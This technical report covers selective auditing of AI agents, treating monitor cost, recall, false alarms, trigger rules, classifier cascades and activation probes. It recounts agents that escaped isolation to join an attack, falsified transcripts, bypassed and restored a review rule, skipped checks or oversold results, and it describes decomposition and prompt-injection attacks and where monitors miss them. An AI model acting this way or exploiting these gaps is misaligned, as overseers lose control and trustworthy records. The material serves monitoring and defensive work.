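# Selective auditing of AI systems: triggers, random samples and the measurement of what they miss

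## What AI auditing reads and what it costs

In selective auditing, a careful reader examines only part of what AI systems do. Companies run language models as chatbots and as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A busy service produces more activity than its operator has the resources to read closely, so the reader gets some work selected by a test that costs little to run and some selected at random. The rest goes unread.

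This report counts AI activity in runs. A run is one complete piece of work by an AI system, either a conversation or an agent's task with all its steps. An auditor, usually a strong language model, reads a run carefully and judges whether it is harmful. It flags the run if it decides that the run needs a response or human review. A trigger is a cheap test that selects runs to send to the auditor. Under full monitoring, the auditor reads every run, or every action in every run. Operators consider auditing more selectively because full monitoring is expensive.

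### What a run contains

An agent is a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and emits either text or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as search the web, run code or send an email (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The tool's output joins the conversation, and the loop starts again. The record of a run therefore holds the user's messages, the model's replies, the exact contents of the tool calls, and the tools' outputs. It may also hold the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting, if the developer keeps it and shows it to the auditor.

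One simulated run from that benchmark has 72 messages. The user asks for information about a company's employee portal, then for a draft email in the voice of the IT department, then for a new email account. Later, the user has the agent send the email to employees, save the replies to a spreadsheet, log in with the passwords they contain and email out the stolen data. Unrelated harmless requests are mixed in. An auditor that saw only the creation of the email account would have no reason to object. Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack, because the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. They also study prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction arrives inside a tool result, such as an email that the agent opens. In other cases, the agent misbehaves without anyone asking it to.

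The auditor receives instructions and some or all of the run, writes a short rationale, and returns a score, which in the benchmark is from 1 to 10. A score at or above the operator's threshold raises a flag. The instructions strongly affect the results. On the prompt injection runs, Pramod and colleagues gave one model the full history and asked about the intent of the tasks in it. Even at its strictest usable threshold, the model flagged 63% of the harmless runs. When they gave it the same history but asked about the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of the harmful runs while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

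All this assumes that the record is accurate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making the record show one command while a different one ran. Though small, these falsifications support Rein's position in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that an operator should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted input and protect the logging system like any other security-critical software.

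### Before the action or after it

An auditor can read a run while it is in progress or after it ends. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) call the first online monitoring and the second offline auditing, which uses logs. They pair online monitoring with interventions, so when their monitor predicts a violation, it can change the agent's input or replace the agent's next action.

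Only checking a tool call before it executes can prevent the harm, and some harms, such as a data leak, cannot be undone. But this delays every checked action, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Reviewing afterwards causes no delay and lets the auditor see how the run ended, which some rules require. An auditor can check a ban on transactions above $10,000 without human authorization at the moment of the transaction, but must wait to check a rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid, because the payment may properly come months later.

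Many real cases fall between the two because the review starts while a long run is still under way. Rein links to OpenAI's account of an agent that had found a route to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but it took another 2.5 hours for someone to stop the run.

Pramod and colleagues measured how well monitors time their flags. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that completes the harmful goal. In the phishing run above, it lasts from message 25, where the agent starts to send the email, to message 68, where the stolen data leaves. On decomposition attacks, a monitor that read the full history and judged the agent's actions flagged 94% of harmful runs, but at best it placed its first flag inside the window in only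 43%. Nearly all of the shortfall was due to flags that came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still correctly identifies a harmful run for someone reviewing it afterwards, but it would make a system that blocks actions stop an agent that has not yet done anything wrong.

### Recall, false alarms and base rates

A hypothetical service handles one million runs a month, of which 200 are harmful. Its auditor reads every run, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The two percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.

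| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful runs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless runs | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| All runs | 10,158 | 989,842 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful runs that the auditor flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 9,998 of 999,800, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful, here one in 5,000, or 0.02%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 160 of 10,158, or about 1.6%. A person working through the flags would therefore open more than 60 runs for each harmful one found.

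That last number surprises people who meet it for the first time, because an auditor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate sounds good. The trouble lies in the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

and when b is tiny, the harmless runs swamp the denominator. In the main set of decomposition runs that Pramod and colleagues built, 582 of 1,165 are harmful. The same auditor would reach a precision of about 99% there. They leave precision-based scores out of their results for this reason, and report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate instead. Neither recall nor the false-alarm rate changes merely because harmful runs become rarer, so both can carry over from a test to a deployment, provided that the runs in the test resemble the real ones.

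One study measured how often coding agents seriously misbehave in practice, using 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own use. A strong language model judged each transcript against a detailed rubric, and whenever it called something severe, a second model argued the opposite case. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. The rate of severe overselling, meaning claims of success that the record does not support, was 1.8%. One agent removed the rule that required a reviewer's approval, merged its code into the main branch, which triggered a deployment, and then put the rule back.

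These rates are averages over sessions that varied widely. A single user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules for the agents to break. Many other sessions contained no check that an agent could have evaded. The rate might be higher than 1.9% for an operator whose agents work under many rules, and far lower for one whose agents mostly answer questions.

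The invented service has a base rate about a hundred times lower than either figure. It represents more serious and rarer events than a skipped code review, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems or a user getting an AI to help with a crime.

### The price of reading

Language model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages somewhat less than a word. They charge one price for what the model reads and another for what it writes. Pramod and colleagues put the cost of monitoring one run as

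cost = κ_in · Σ ℓ(V_t) + κ_out · N_s · Σ ℓ(o_t)

where both sums run over the moments t at which the auditor makes a check. V_t is the text that the auditor sees at that moment, o_t is the rationale and score that it writes, and ℓ counts tokens. N_s is the number of times the auditor answers at each check so that the operator can average the scores, five for most of the models in the benchmark. The two prices per token, κ_in and κ_out, differ roughly tenfold between cheap and expensive models.

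The first sum is where costs can run away. An auditor that sees each message once, by itself, reads at most the length of the run. So does an auditor that reads the whole run a single time at the end. But an auditor that checks after every message, with the full history in view each time, reads the first message again at every later check, the second almost as often, and so on. If a run has n messages of ℓ tokens each, the total is

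ℓ + 2ℓ + 3ℓ + … + nℓ = ℓ · n(n + 1)/2

which grows with the square of n. A run of 100 messages at 500 tokens each is 50,000 tokens long, and re-reading it at every message takes 2,525,000. With 200 messages the run is 100,000 tokens long and the re-reading takes 10,050,000. Doubling the length of the run has quadrupled the cost.

Actual bills grow more slowly than the quadratic formula implies. An auditor may run a check only when the agent speaks or acts, and not after user messages or tool results. Pramod and colleagues think that such choices, together with the uneven lengths of real messages, matter more in practice than the formula. Asking the auditor to reason step by step raises the bill, because it then writes ten to a hundred times as much.

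Showing the auditor one message at a time saves money, but the benchmark suggests that it misses more attacks. With at most 10% false alarms, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of decomposition attacks and 82% of prompt injections. The monitor that judged actions with the full history in view caught 94% and more than 99%, respectively. The full history is worth the extra cost, at least on these synthetic runs, which were all written by one model.

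Alamdari and colleagues monitor long runs without asking a language model to reason about the whole record. The operator writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen before or after what. A language model only labels events ("payment confirmed", "product shipped"), and ordinary software updates the formula as each label arrives. In their experiments, small labelling models matched or beat much stronger models that judged the whole record. The method needs rules that somebody can state in advance, so it is better suited to checking invoices than to detecting new kinds of attack.

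For all these reasons, operators who want to save money often review runs once, after they end. Investigating a known incident closely can be expensive. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices looking into the Hugging Face attack. METR estimates that they used roughly $400,000 in API credits, the prepaid allowance for calling a company's models, which OpenAI supplied free. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. With so much material, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

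The credits come to about $300 per transcript, but that overstates the cost of reading one, since the credits also paid for experiments and for work on the agents' messages. Even so, understanding a run thoroughly costs far more than a first look, and no operator could study every run that closely.

### The price of looking into flags

Someone has to review each flag by opening the run, working out what the agent was doing and why the auditor flagged it, and deciding whether to act. If this takes ten minutes per flag at the invented service, the 10,158 flags in the table would take 1,693 hours a month, the work of ten or eleven full-time staff.

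Almost all of that time depends on the false-alarm rate rather than the amount of harm. Without any of the 200 harmful runs, the reviewers would still face about 10,000 flags. At this scale, rates that look strict in research can produce more flags than reviewers can handle. The 10% ceiling that Pramod and colleagues use would allow nearly 100,000 false flags a month here, or more than 16,000 hours of review. They note that earlier work on AI control, a field that treats the agent itself as a possible adversary, allowed human review of 2% of runs, which would still take 3,333 hours for a million runs.

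### The bill for one million runs

Calculating the auditor's own bill at the invented service requires two more assumptions, that tokens cost $1 per million for both reading and writing and that the auditor uses 47,800 tokens on each run. The price is made up, but the token count comes from a benchmark test of a two-stage auditor for agents. Runs at a real service could be much shorter or longer.

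At those rates, a single audit costs 4.78 cents. Auditing every run, at one million runs a month, takes 47.8 billion tokens and costs $47,800 a month, not counting human review. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the reviewers cost more than the auditor once their time costs more than about $28 an hour.

The $47,800 also assumes that the auditor reads the history only once, from start to finish. If the auditor instead checked the history in 50 equal steps, rereading everything up to that point each time, it would cost 25.5 times as much, or about $1.2 million a month.

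Whether $47,800 is a lot depends on the operator. OpenAI comes close to full monitoring of its own agents, and a company that earns a dollar from each run could easily pay five cents to audit it. A service that earns a few cents per run could not. Auditing one run in ten would cut the token bill to $4,780, but a random tenth would contain only about 20 of the 200 harmful runs.

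## Writing rules that trigger an audit

A trigger is worth building if it finds more harm than a random sample of the same size. The simplest triggers are rules, which ordinary software can check against a log at almost no cost. For example, a rule might send a run to the auditor if the agent deletes a file or emails an address outside the company. A rule fires when a run or an action meets its conditions, and its escalation rate is the share of activity it sends to the auditor.

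To write rules, an operator lists the harms it worries about, finds a logged event that each harm can't happen without, and describes that event precisely enough for software to match it. The operator then counts how often each rule fires on ordinary work, and revises any rule that misses harmful cases.

### From a harm to an event in the log

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list. It tests agents on 356 simulated office tasks and sorts the risks into eight categories: security compromise, data loss, privacy breaches, unsafe code, financial loss, malicious content, legal violations and harmful decisions. Each category comes with a scenario, such as an agent that leaks a private key while setting up a server. The scenarios are more useful than the categories, because an engineer can write a rule for copying personnel files into a public folder but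 not for "privacy breach" in general. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, think that the companies deploying agents should specify which failures to look for, since they know which ones their industry can tolerate.

The table gives some illustrations of the next two steps.

| Harm | Event it has to pass through | Possible rule |
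| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked private key | Text leaves the system | An outbound action contains text in the format of a key |
| Deleted system files | A delete command runs | The command targets a protected folder |
| Exposed employee records | The agent reads the records, then shares them | A read of a personnel file precedes a write to a public folder |
| Fraudulent payment | Money moves | The payee is new to this account |
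| Abusive message to staff | The agent sends a message | No narrow rule; the harm is in the meaning |

The best event to trigger an audit is one that has to happen for the harm to occur. A user who wants an agent to help steal data can word the request in many ways, but the data still has to leave the system, so a rule can trigger on the transfer instead of the wording.

Some harms have no such event, as the last row shows. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed thousands of recorded agent runs through rule-checking software in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In one collection of attacks, about 29% were harmful only because of what some text meant. In another collection, where most unsafe records are of that kind, their general-purpose rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, not much better than chance. Harms like these call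 for a classifier, which the next section covers.

The log also has to record the events that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues wanted rules such as "no deletion without earlier approval", but none of the 6,899 runs they examined from AgentDojo, a public set of recorded attacks on agents, contained an approval. The user in those runs speaks only once, at the start, and has no chance to approve anything, so the rule fired on every deletion. None of the three attack collections they studied had real timestamps, so the collections could not be used to test a rule like "no more than two door unlockings in six hours". They propose that logs record twelve things about each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far to trust the origin of the data. Operators would do well to check their logs against that list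 before writing rules.

### Single-event rules, sequence rules and run-level signs

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of an event, one or more conditions, and a response. One rule applies whenever an agent is about to run Python code. If the code fetches content from a website outside an approved list and outputs it, the user must inspect the code before it runs.

In selective auditing, a rule that fires calls the auditor instead of blocking the task. A false alarm then costs a few cents, so the rule can be broader. The auditor's check is also necessary because the flagged work may be harmless. In one risk category that Wang and colleagues tested, their rule fired on all 24 programs that the agent wrote, and the researchers judged all 24 harmless after inspecting them.

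A single-event rule examines one action by itself. It can check the action's type (a shell command, a payment, an email) or search its contents for a text pattern. Such rules are easy to write, but they have trouble separating attacks from ordinary work when the agent's job requires the same kind of action as the attack. Kekatos and colleagues in effect wrote five such rules, covering deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. On AgentDojo, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. On the banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%, because customers ask a banking agent to pay people.

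A sequence rule tests the current action together with earlier ones in the same run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly document and draft a message about it. The agent plans to read the document, summarise it, write the message and then send it. The user is allowed to read the document, and the agent is allowed to send messages, so a rule that checks each step separately does not fire. The harm is that confidential content leaves the company, and a sequence rule can catch this by firing on any external message that follows a confidential read.

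Kekatos and colleagues measured how much the earlier steps help. Two of the AgentDojo banking runs make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run the money goes to a supplier whom the account has paid before. In the attack it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. Their sequence rule can be written as

transfer(p) and not previously known_payee(p)

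which means that it fires on a transfer to payee p unless p has already appeared in the account's records. A rule that fired on every transfer had caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks and fired on 44.0% of the harmless runs. The sequence rule caught 70.0% and fired on 24.0%. It gave up about a ninth of its detections to remove nearly half of its false alarms.

Sequence rules are only as reliable as the history they use, and outsiders write some of that history, for example in emails the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues therefore advise accepting a payee as known only if the agent's own lookup returned the name. In their replays, this precaution lost no detections and added no false alarms. Sequence rules also cannot connect events in different runs, so they miss harm spread over many runs.

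An operator may already have written some sequence rules into an agent's instructions without thinking of them as such. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into rules that software can check, including rules about the order of actions. For an airline's booking agent, one such rule requires that the payment method in a booking already exist in the customer's profile. AgentPex extracts only what the instructions state explicitly, so its rules don't cover anything the operator took for granted.

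Run-level signs describe a run as a whole, so an operator can often check them only after the run ends. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading runs that produced tool errors, that hit or nearly hit a limit on tokens or steps, or that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. An agent that finishes a long task almost at once may have found an unintended shortcut. The paper also suggests looking at models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones.

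These signs come from people checking whether their tests of AI systems had worked. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and characteristic ways of failing. Audits triggered by these signs would often find a broken tool or a difficult task. But the signs require no theory of what the agent did wrong, so they usefully supplement rules that do.

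Text patterns work better on software error messages, which have fixed forms, than on text written by models, which varies in wording. A search for "permission denied" finds nearly every instance of that error. Dubois and colleagues suspected that models were refusing some of the hacking challenges in a test, and searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed clear ones that used other words, and the wording differed between generations of models. They had a language model classify the transcripts instead.

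### Counting how often a rule fires

An operator can estimate a rule's escalation rate without labelling anything, by running the rule over last month's logs and counting the runs it flags. Harmful runs are so rare that nearly all of the flagged runs will be harmless.

The number of runs that the rules flag determines the cost of auditing. If the invented service adopted the five rules of Kekatos and colleagues, and they performed as they did on AgentDojo, they would send about 293,000 runs a month to the auditor, including 140 of the 200 harmful ones. At 4.78 cents per run, this would cost about $14,000, and an auditor with 80% recall would flag 112 of the 140. A random sample of the same size would contain about 59 harmful runs, of which the auditor would flag 47. Rules that raise far too many false alarms to be used for blocking actions can therefore still more than double the number of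 harmful runs found for the same money. Auditing every run would flag 160 harmful runs and cost $47,800.

Narrower rules each select fewer runs, but together they can still select many. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, includes a rule that fired on 158 of 7,006 samples, a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At the invented service, one such rule would escalate about 23,000 runs a month, and ten would escalate about 230,000 if they all fired on different runs. In practice rules overlap, so the operator should count how many runs the whole set selects and, for each rule, how many runs no other rule selects. A rule that adds thousands of runs and has never led to a correct flag is a candidate for removal.

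Small samples make these counts unreliable. Kekatos and colleagues had only 123 harmless runs, so the 95% confidence interval for their 29.3% rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. At the invented service, the difference between those two limits is about 158,000 runs a month. An operator with real logs could reduce this uncertainty by using a larger sample.

### Revising a rule from missed cases

Vijayvargiya and colleagues remark that rule-based checks often need several rounds of revision against what agents do. Sometimes the cause is a simple error. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for short strings, including "ack", which also occurs in "Slack". Their software therefore mistook ordinary Slack actions for approvals, and the rules did not fire. After they fixed this and a similar bug, the detection rate rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs that triggered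 the rules fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

Other errors involve judgment, because a broader rule catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise guarding against misses first, since a person can easily weed out the false positives. That advice applies when there are few enough hits for a person to check, and at much larger volumes if an auditor checks them instead.

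*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that expert rules can flag far too many safe runs or miss far too many unsafe ones. Rules for agents that run code caught 97.4% of the unsafe runs, but only 54.4% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. Rules for simulated household robots never flagged a safe run, but they caught only 32.7% of the unsafe ones.

Their system revises the rules automatically from runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the misses and false alarms and searches for the conditions that best separate them. It then tries adding a condition, adding an exception, dropping a condition, or adding a new branch to the rule. In their running example, a rule fires on any network call and wrongly flags nine scripts that are only installing software, so the system adds an exception for software installers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials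 by a route it does not cover, so the system adds a branch that fires when a program reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

To test the method, Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the runs and tried them on the other 30%. The revised coding rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe runs with no false alarms. The revised robot rules caught 88.9%, and 80% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. Ma and colleagues also report higher scores from what they describe as a separate held-out test. But the robot figures from that test imply 52 unsafe runs, which is all the unsafe runs in the dataset, so the 70/30 test is the better guide.

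Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the system, which ranked conditions by how many cases they covered. It improved the robot rules somewhat but made the coding rules worse overall. The revised coding rules raised no false alarms, but recall fell from 97.4% to 31.6%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the revised coding rules suited the runs that the system had learned from but failed on new ones.

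An operator needs missed cases to make any revision to its rules, but it will never see one if it reads only the runs those rules select. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of the runs that a detector did not pick out. Random sampling, covered in a later section, therefore helps operators improve their rules as well as catch cases the rules miss.

### The Purdue two-stage auditor

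Language models can both write and apply rules. In one of the *AgentSpec* tests, model-written rules reached about 71% recall. For *Trident*, models wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that met their criteria for a good rule. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) of Purdue University had a language model revise both the rules and the auditor's instructions, and they measured what selective auditing loses compared with auditing every action.

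The system checks each action before the agent takes it. A set of rules called the gate, which covers single events and sequences of events, determines whether to call the auditor. The auditor receives the agent's most recent records, the task description and a description of each rule that fired. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system blocks the action and shuts the agent down. Telling the auditor which rules fired is sensible because a careful reader can miss what a mechanical check finds. On 6% to 15% of the OpenAgentSafety tasks, depending on the agent, a language model judge called a run safe even though a check of the final files and databases had found actual damage.

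Zhang and colleagues used the published OpenAgentSafety runs of four models. Each run already had two labels, one from the check of the final state and one from the language model judge. They kept only runs on which the two labels agreed, and dropped runs in which the agent tried something harmful without completing it. This left 303 runs across 145 tasks. This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, but the test is probably easier than real work, which includes ambiguous cases like the ones they removed.

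They split the runs by task, so no task appeared in both halves. The development half had 154 runs, 80 for tuning and 74 for validation. The test half had 149 runs, 81 harmful and 68 harmless.

Tuning began with a single broad rule, which audited every action that could change something or send information out, and a generic prompt for the auditor. In each of five rounds, a second instance of the auditor's model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the current rules and prompt, counts of how often each rule had fired, and examples of missed and wrongly flagged runs. It then proposed replacements. To discourage memorisation, its instructions forbade copying file names or specific values from the examples. The system accepted a proposal only if it raised the score

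J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

where TPR is recall, FPR is the false-alarm rate, C is the average number of audit tokens per run, and C₀ is what the starting rule and prompt used. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so saving all of the starting cost would be worth as much as ten percentage points of recall. In the last round, the system caught 95.0% of the harmful tuning runs, flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones and used 15,700 tokens per run, against 34,300 at the start:

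J = 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3 = 0.829

The starting score was 0.325.

| Runs | What the auditor read | Recall | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning (80) | Untuned gate | 47.5% | 5.0% | 6.69 | 34,300 |
| Tuning (80) | Tuned gate | 95.0% | 7.5% | 2.52 | 15,700 |
| Validation (74) | Untuned gate | 31.7% | 12.1% | 4.38 | 17,700 |
| Validation (74) | Tuned gate | 78.0% | 24.2% | 2.28 | 13,200 |
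| Test (149) | Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Test (149) | Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Test (149) | Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

On the test runs, the tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing, but its recall was 8.7 percentage points lower. It also cut the number of harmless runs flagged from eight to four.

The untuned gate's rule, "Audit anything that could change something", sent four fifths of all actions to the auditor. The gate cost 71% as much as full auditing and missed almost two thirds of the harmful runs. The rule is probably not the only cause of those misses, since it skipped only about 1.5 actions per run. The untuned gate also came with the generic prompt, and Pramod and colleagues found that an auditor's instructions can change its results enormously. Zhang and colleagues did not try the broad rule with the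 tuned prompt, so the two effects cannot be separated. Either way, a rule that sends nearly everything to the auditor saves little and does not help the auditor recognise harm.

The table also shows why tuned rules need a test on unseen tasks. Recall fell from 95.0% on the tuning runs to 72.8% on the test runs. An operator that looked only at the tuning runs would think the rules missed one harmful run in twenty, but they missed more than one in four on new tasks.

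The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. It doubled to 24.2% (eight of 33 runs) in validation, even though 32 of the 51 validation tasks had also appeared in tuning, then fell to 5.9% (four of 68) on entirely new tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high rate to harmless runs that repeatedly drew suspicious labels. Both samples are small, and the true rate in a new deployment could plausibly be near either figure.

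### What the tuned gate missed

Full auditing caught ten harmful test runs that the tuned system missed, while the tuned system caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten, the gate skipped the action that had led full auditing to flag the run. Some of these actions were of a kind or in a form that no rule covered. In two cases, the log recorded too little about the action for any rule to match it, so those cases call for better logging.

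In the other five runs, the gate worked. The auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly, or gave too few suspicious labels to flag the run. Changing the rules alone would not reliably fix these failures.

The requirement of three suspicious labels may explain part of the gap between the two systems. An auditor that reads eight actions has more chances to reach three labels than an auditor that reads only two or three actions. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results with only malicious labels counting, recall fell to 61.7% for full auditing and 63.0% for the tuned gate, and the advantage of reading everything disappeared. An operator that moves from full to selective auditing should therefore reconsider its threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold can add false alarms, though. On the validation runs, accumulated suspicion contributed two correct detections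 and five false alarms.

Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 were audits that the model's provider had blocked. The provider blocks some requests that contain harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted every blocked audit as a flag. If they had ignored these refusals, the tuned system's recall could have fallen as low as 55.6%, and full auditing's as low as 64.2%. The exact figures are unknown because auditing stopped at each refusal, and the auditor might have flagged the run later.

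Flagging a run that the auditor cannot read is a reasonable precaution, but it makes recall depend on another company's filter, which may change without notice. In one case, a single word in the task description caused the refusal. Refusals also occur on harmless work, including one of the tuned system's 68 harmless test runs. At that rate, the invented service would get nearly 15,000 extra flags a month.

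Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on two simulated teams of agents. In the first scenario, an outside attacker tried to get the team to reveal a secret key. In the second, a compromised team member tried to get a database destroyed. The gated auditor caught all ten attacks in each scenario and raised no false alarms on ten harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens than full auditing in the first scenario and 86% fewer in the second. Catching ten out of ten is weak evidence, since a system that catches only 74% of attacks would do so about one time in twenty. The harmless runs were also undemanding, as the gate fired only once across the ten in the first scenario and never in the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future tests include legitimate work with sensitive operations. Most of the savings came from these harmless runs, so a team doing a lot of real database maintenance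 would save less.

With the benchmark's token counts, the auditor's bill at the invented service would fall from $47,800 to $14,600 a month. With its recall figures, the auditor would catch about 146 harmful runs instead of 163. The operator would save $33,200 and miss 17 more harmful runs, a saving of roughly $2,000 per additional miss. For many operators, whether that is acceptable would depend on the harm.

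Reviewing the false alarms would cost far more than the tokens. A rate of 5.9% means about 59,000 false flags a month, or 9,800 hours of human review at ten minutes each. The score J does not reflect this because it weights a point of recall and a point of false alarms equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for a test set that is about half harmful, but at the invented service one point of recall is two harmful runs and one point of false alarms is almost 10,000 harmless ones. An operator tuning its own rules should weight false alarms much more heavily than Zhang and colleagues did, or cap flags at the number its reviewers can handle and maximise recall within that cap.

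## Using a cheap classifier as the trigger

Rules do little better than chance at detecting harm that lies only in the meaning of a text, such as an abusive message to a colleague. A classifier can do better because it learns from labelled examples instead of relying on stated conditions. It scores every run, and the operator sends those above a threshold to the auditor. Engineers call this a two-stage cascade.

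A classifier is also easier to adjust than a rule, because an operator who wants fewer audits can raise the score threshold instead of rewriting the rule.

### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

Let c₁ be the cost of scoring one run, c₂ the cost of auditing one run, and e the escalation rate. The operator pays c₁ for every run and c₂ for a share e of them, so the average cost per run is

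cost = c₁ + e·c₂

The cascade is cheaper than full monitoring only if c₁ is less than (1 − e)·c₂. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, uses the same formula. It measures e on harmless inputs alone, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the total cost.

A later Anthropic system shows where the money goes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade whose first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, then

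cost = 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

and the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total, which is the share that they report. Raising the threshold would save this operator very little. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the bill would only fall to a third of the cost of full monitoring. A much larger saving needs a much cheaper first stage.

Recall follows a product rule. The cascade flags a harmful run only if the classifier escalates it and the auditor then recognises the harm, so

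recall = r₁ · r₂

where r₁ is the share of harmful runs that the classifier escalates and r₂ is the share of those escalated runs that the auditor flags. Since r₂ cannot exceed 1, overall recall cannot exceed r₁. If the classifier at the invented service escalates 180 of the 200 harmful runs, the other 20 are lost however good the auditor is.

r₂ can differ from the auditor's recall on all runs, which is 80% in the running example, because the classifier may lose the same subtle runs that the auditor would miss. In the best case, all 20 lost runs are among the 40 that full monitoring would miss, so the cascade still catches 160 and r₂ is 89%. In the worst case, the auditor would have caught all 20, so the cascade catches 140 and r₂ is 78%. If the two stages err independently, the cascade catches 144. An operator can only find out which case applies by testing the stages together.

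False alarm rates multiply in the same way, because the cascade flags a harmless run only if both stages get it wrong. This can make a cascade more accurate than its second stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found settings where their cascade slightly outperformed the strongest single classifier, and they think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes. They also warn that the improvement may not hold against attackers, who may find the weaker first stage easier to fool.

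### Activation probes

The cheapest first stages reuse work that the AI system has already done. When a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. The model uses these numbers to work out what to write next, so they carry a lot of information about what the text means. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

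p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the compute needed for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on a small language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. With a probe, c₁ is therefore close to zero, and the formula reduces to approximately e·c₂.

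Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A company that uses a model through an API needs either the provider's help or a separate classifier that works from the text.

A linear probe scores every token, and these scores have to be combined into one for the whole text. A plain average works badly on long texts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of thousands of harmless tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead kept a running average that gave the most weight to recent tokens, and used its highest value. The plain average did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used 0.6% as much compute as the model it guarded. The running average did better than a classifier that used 2% as much, but not as well as one that used 9%.

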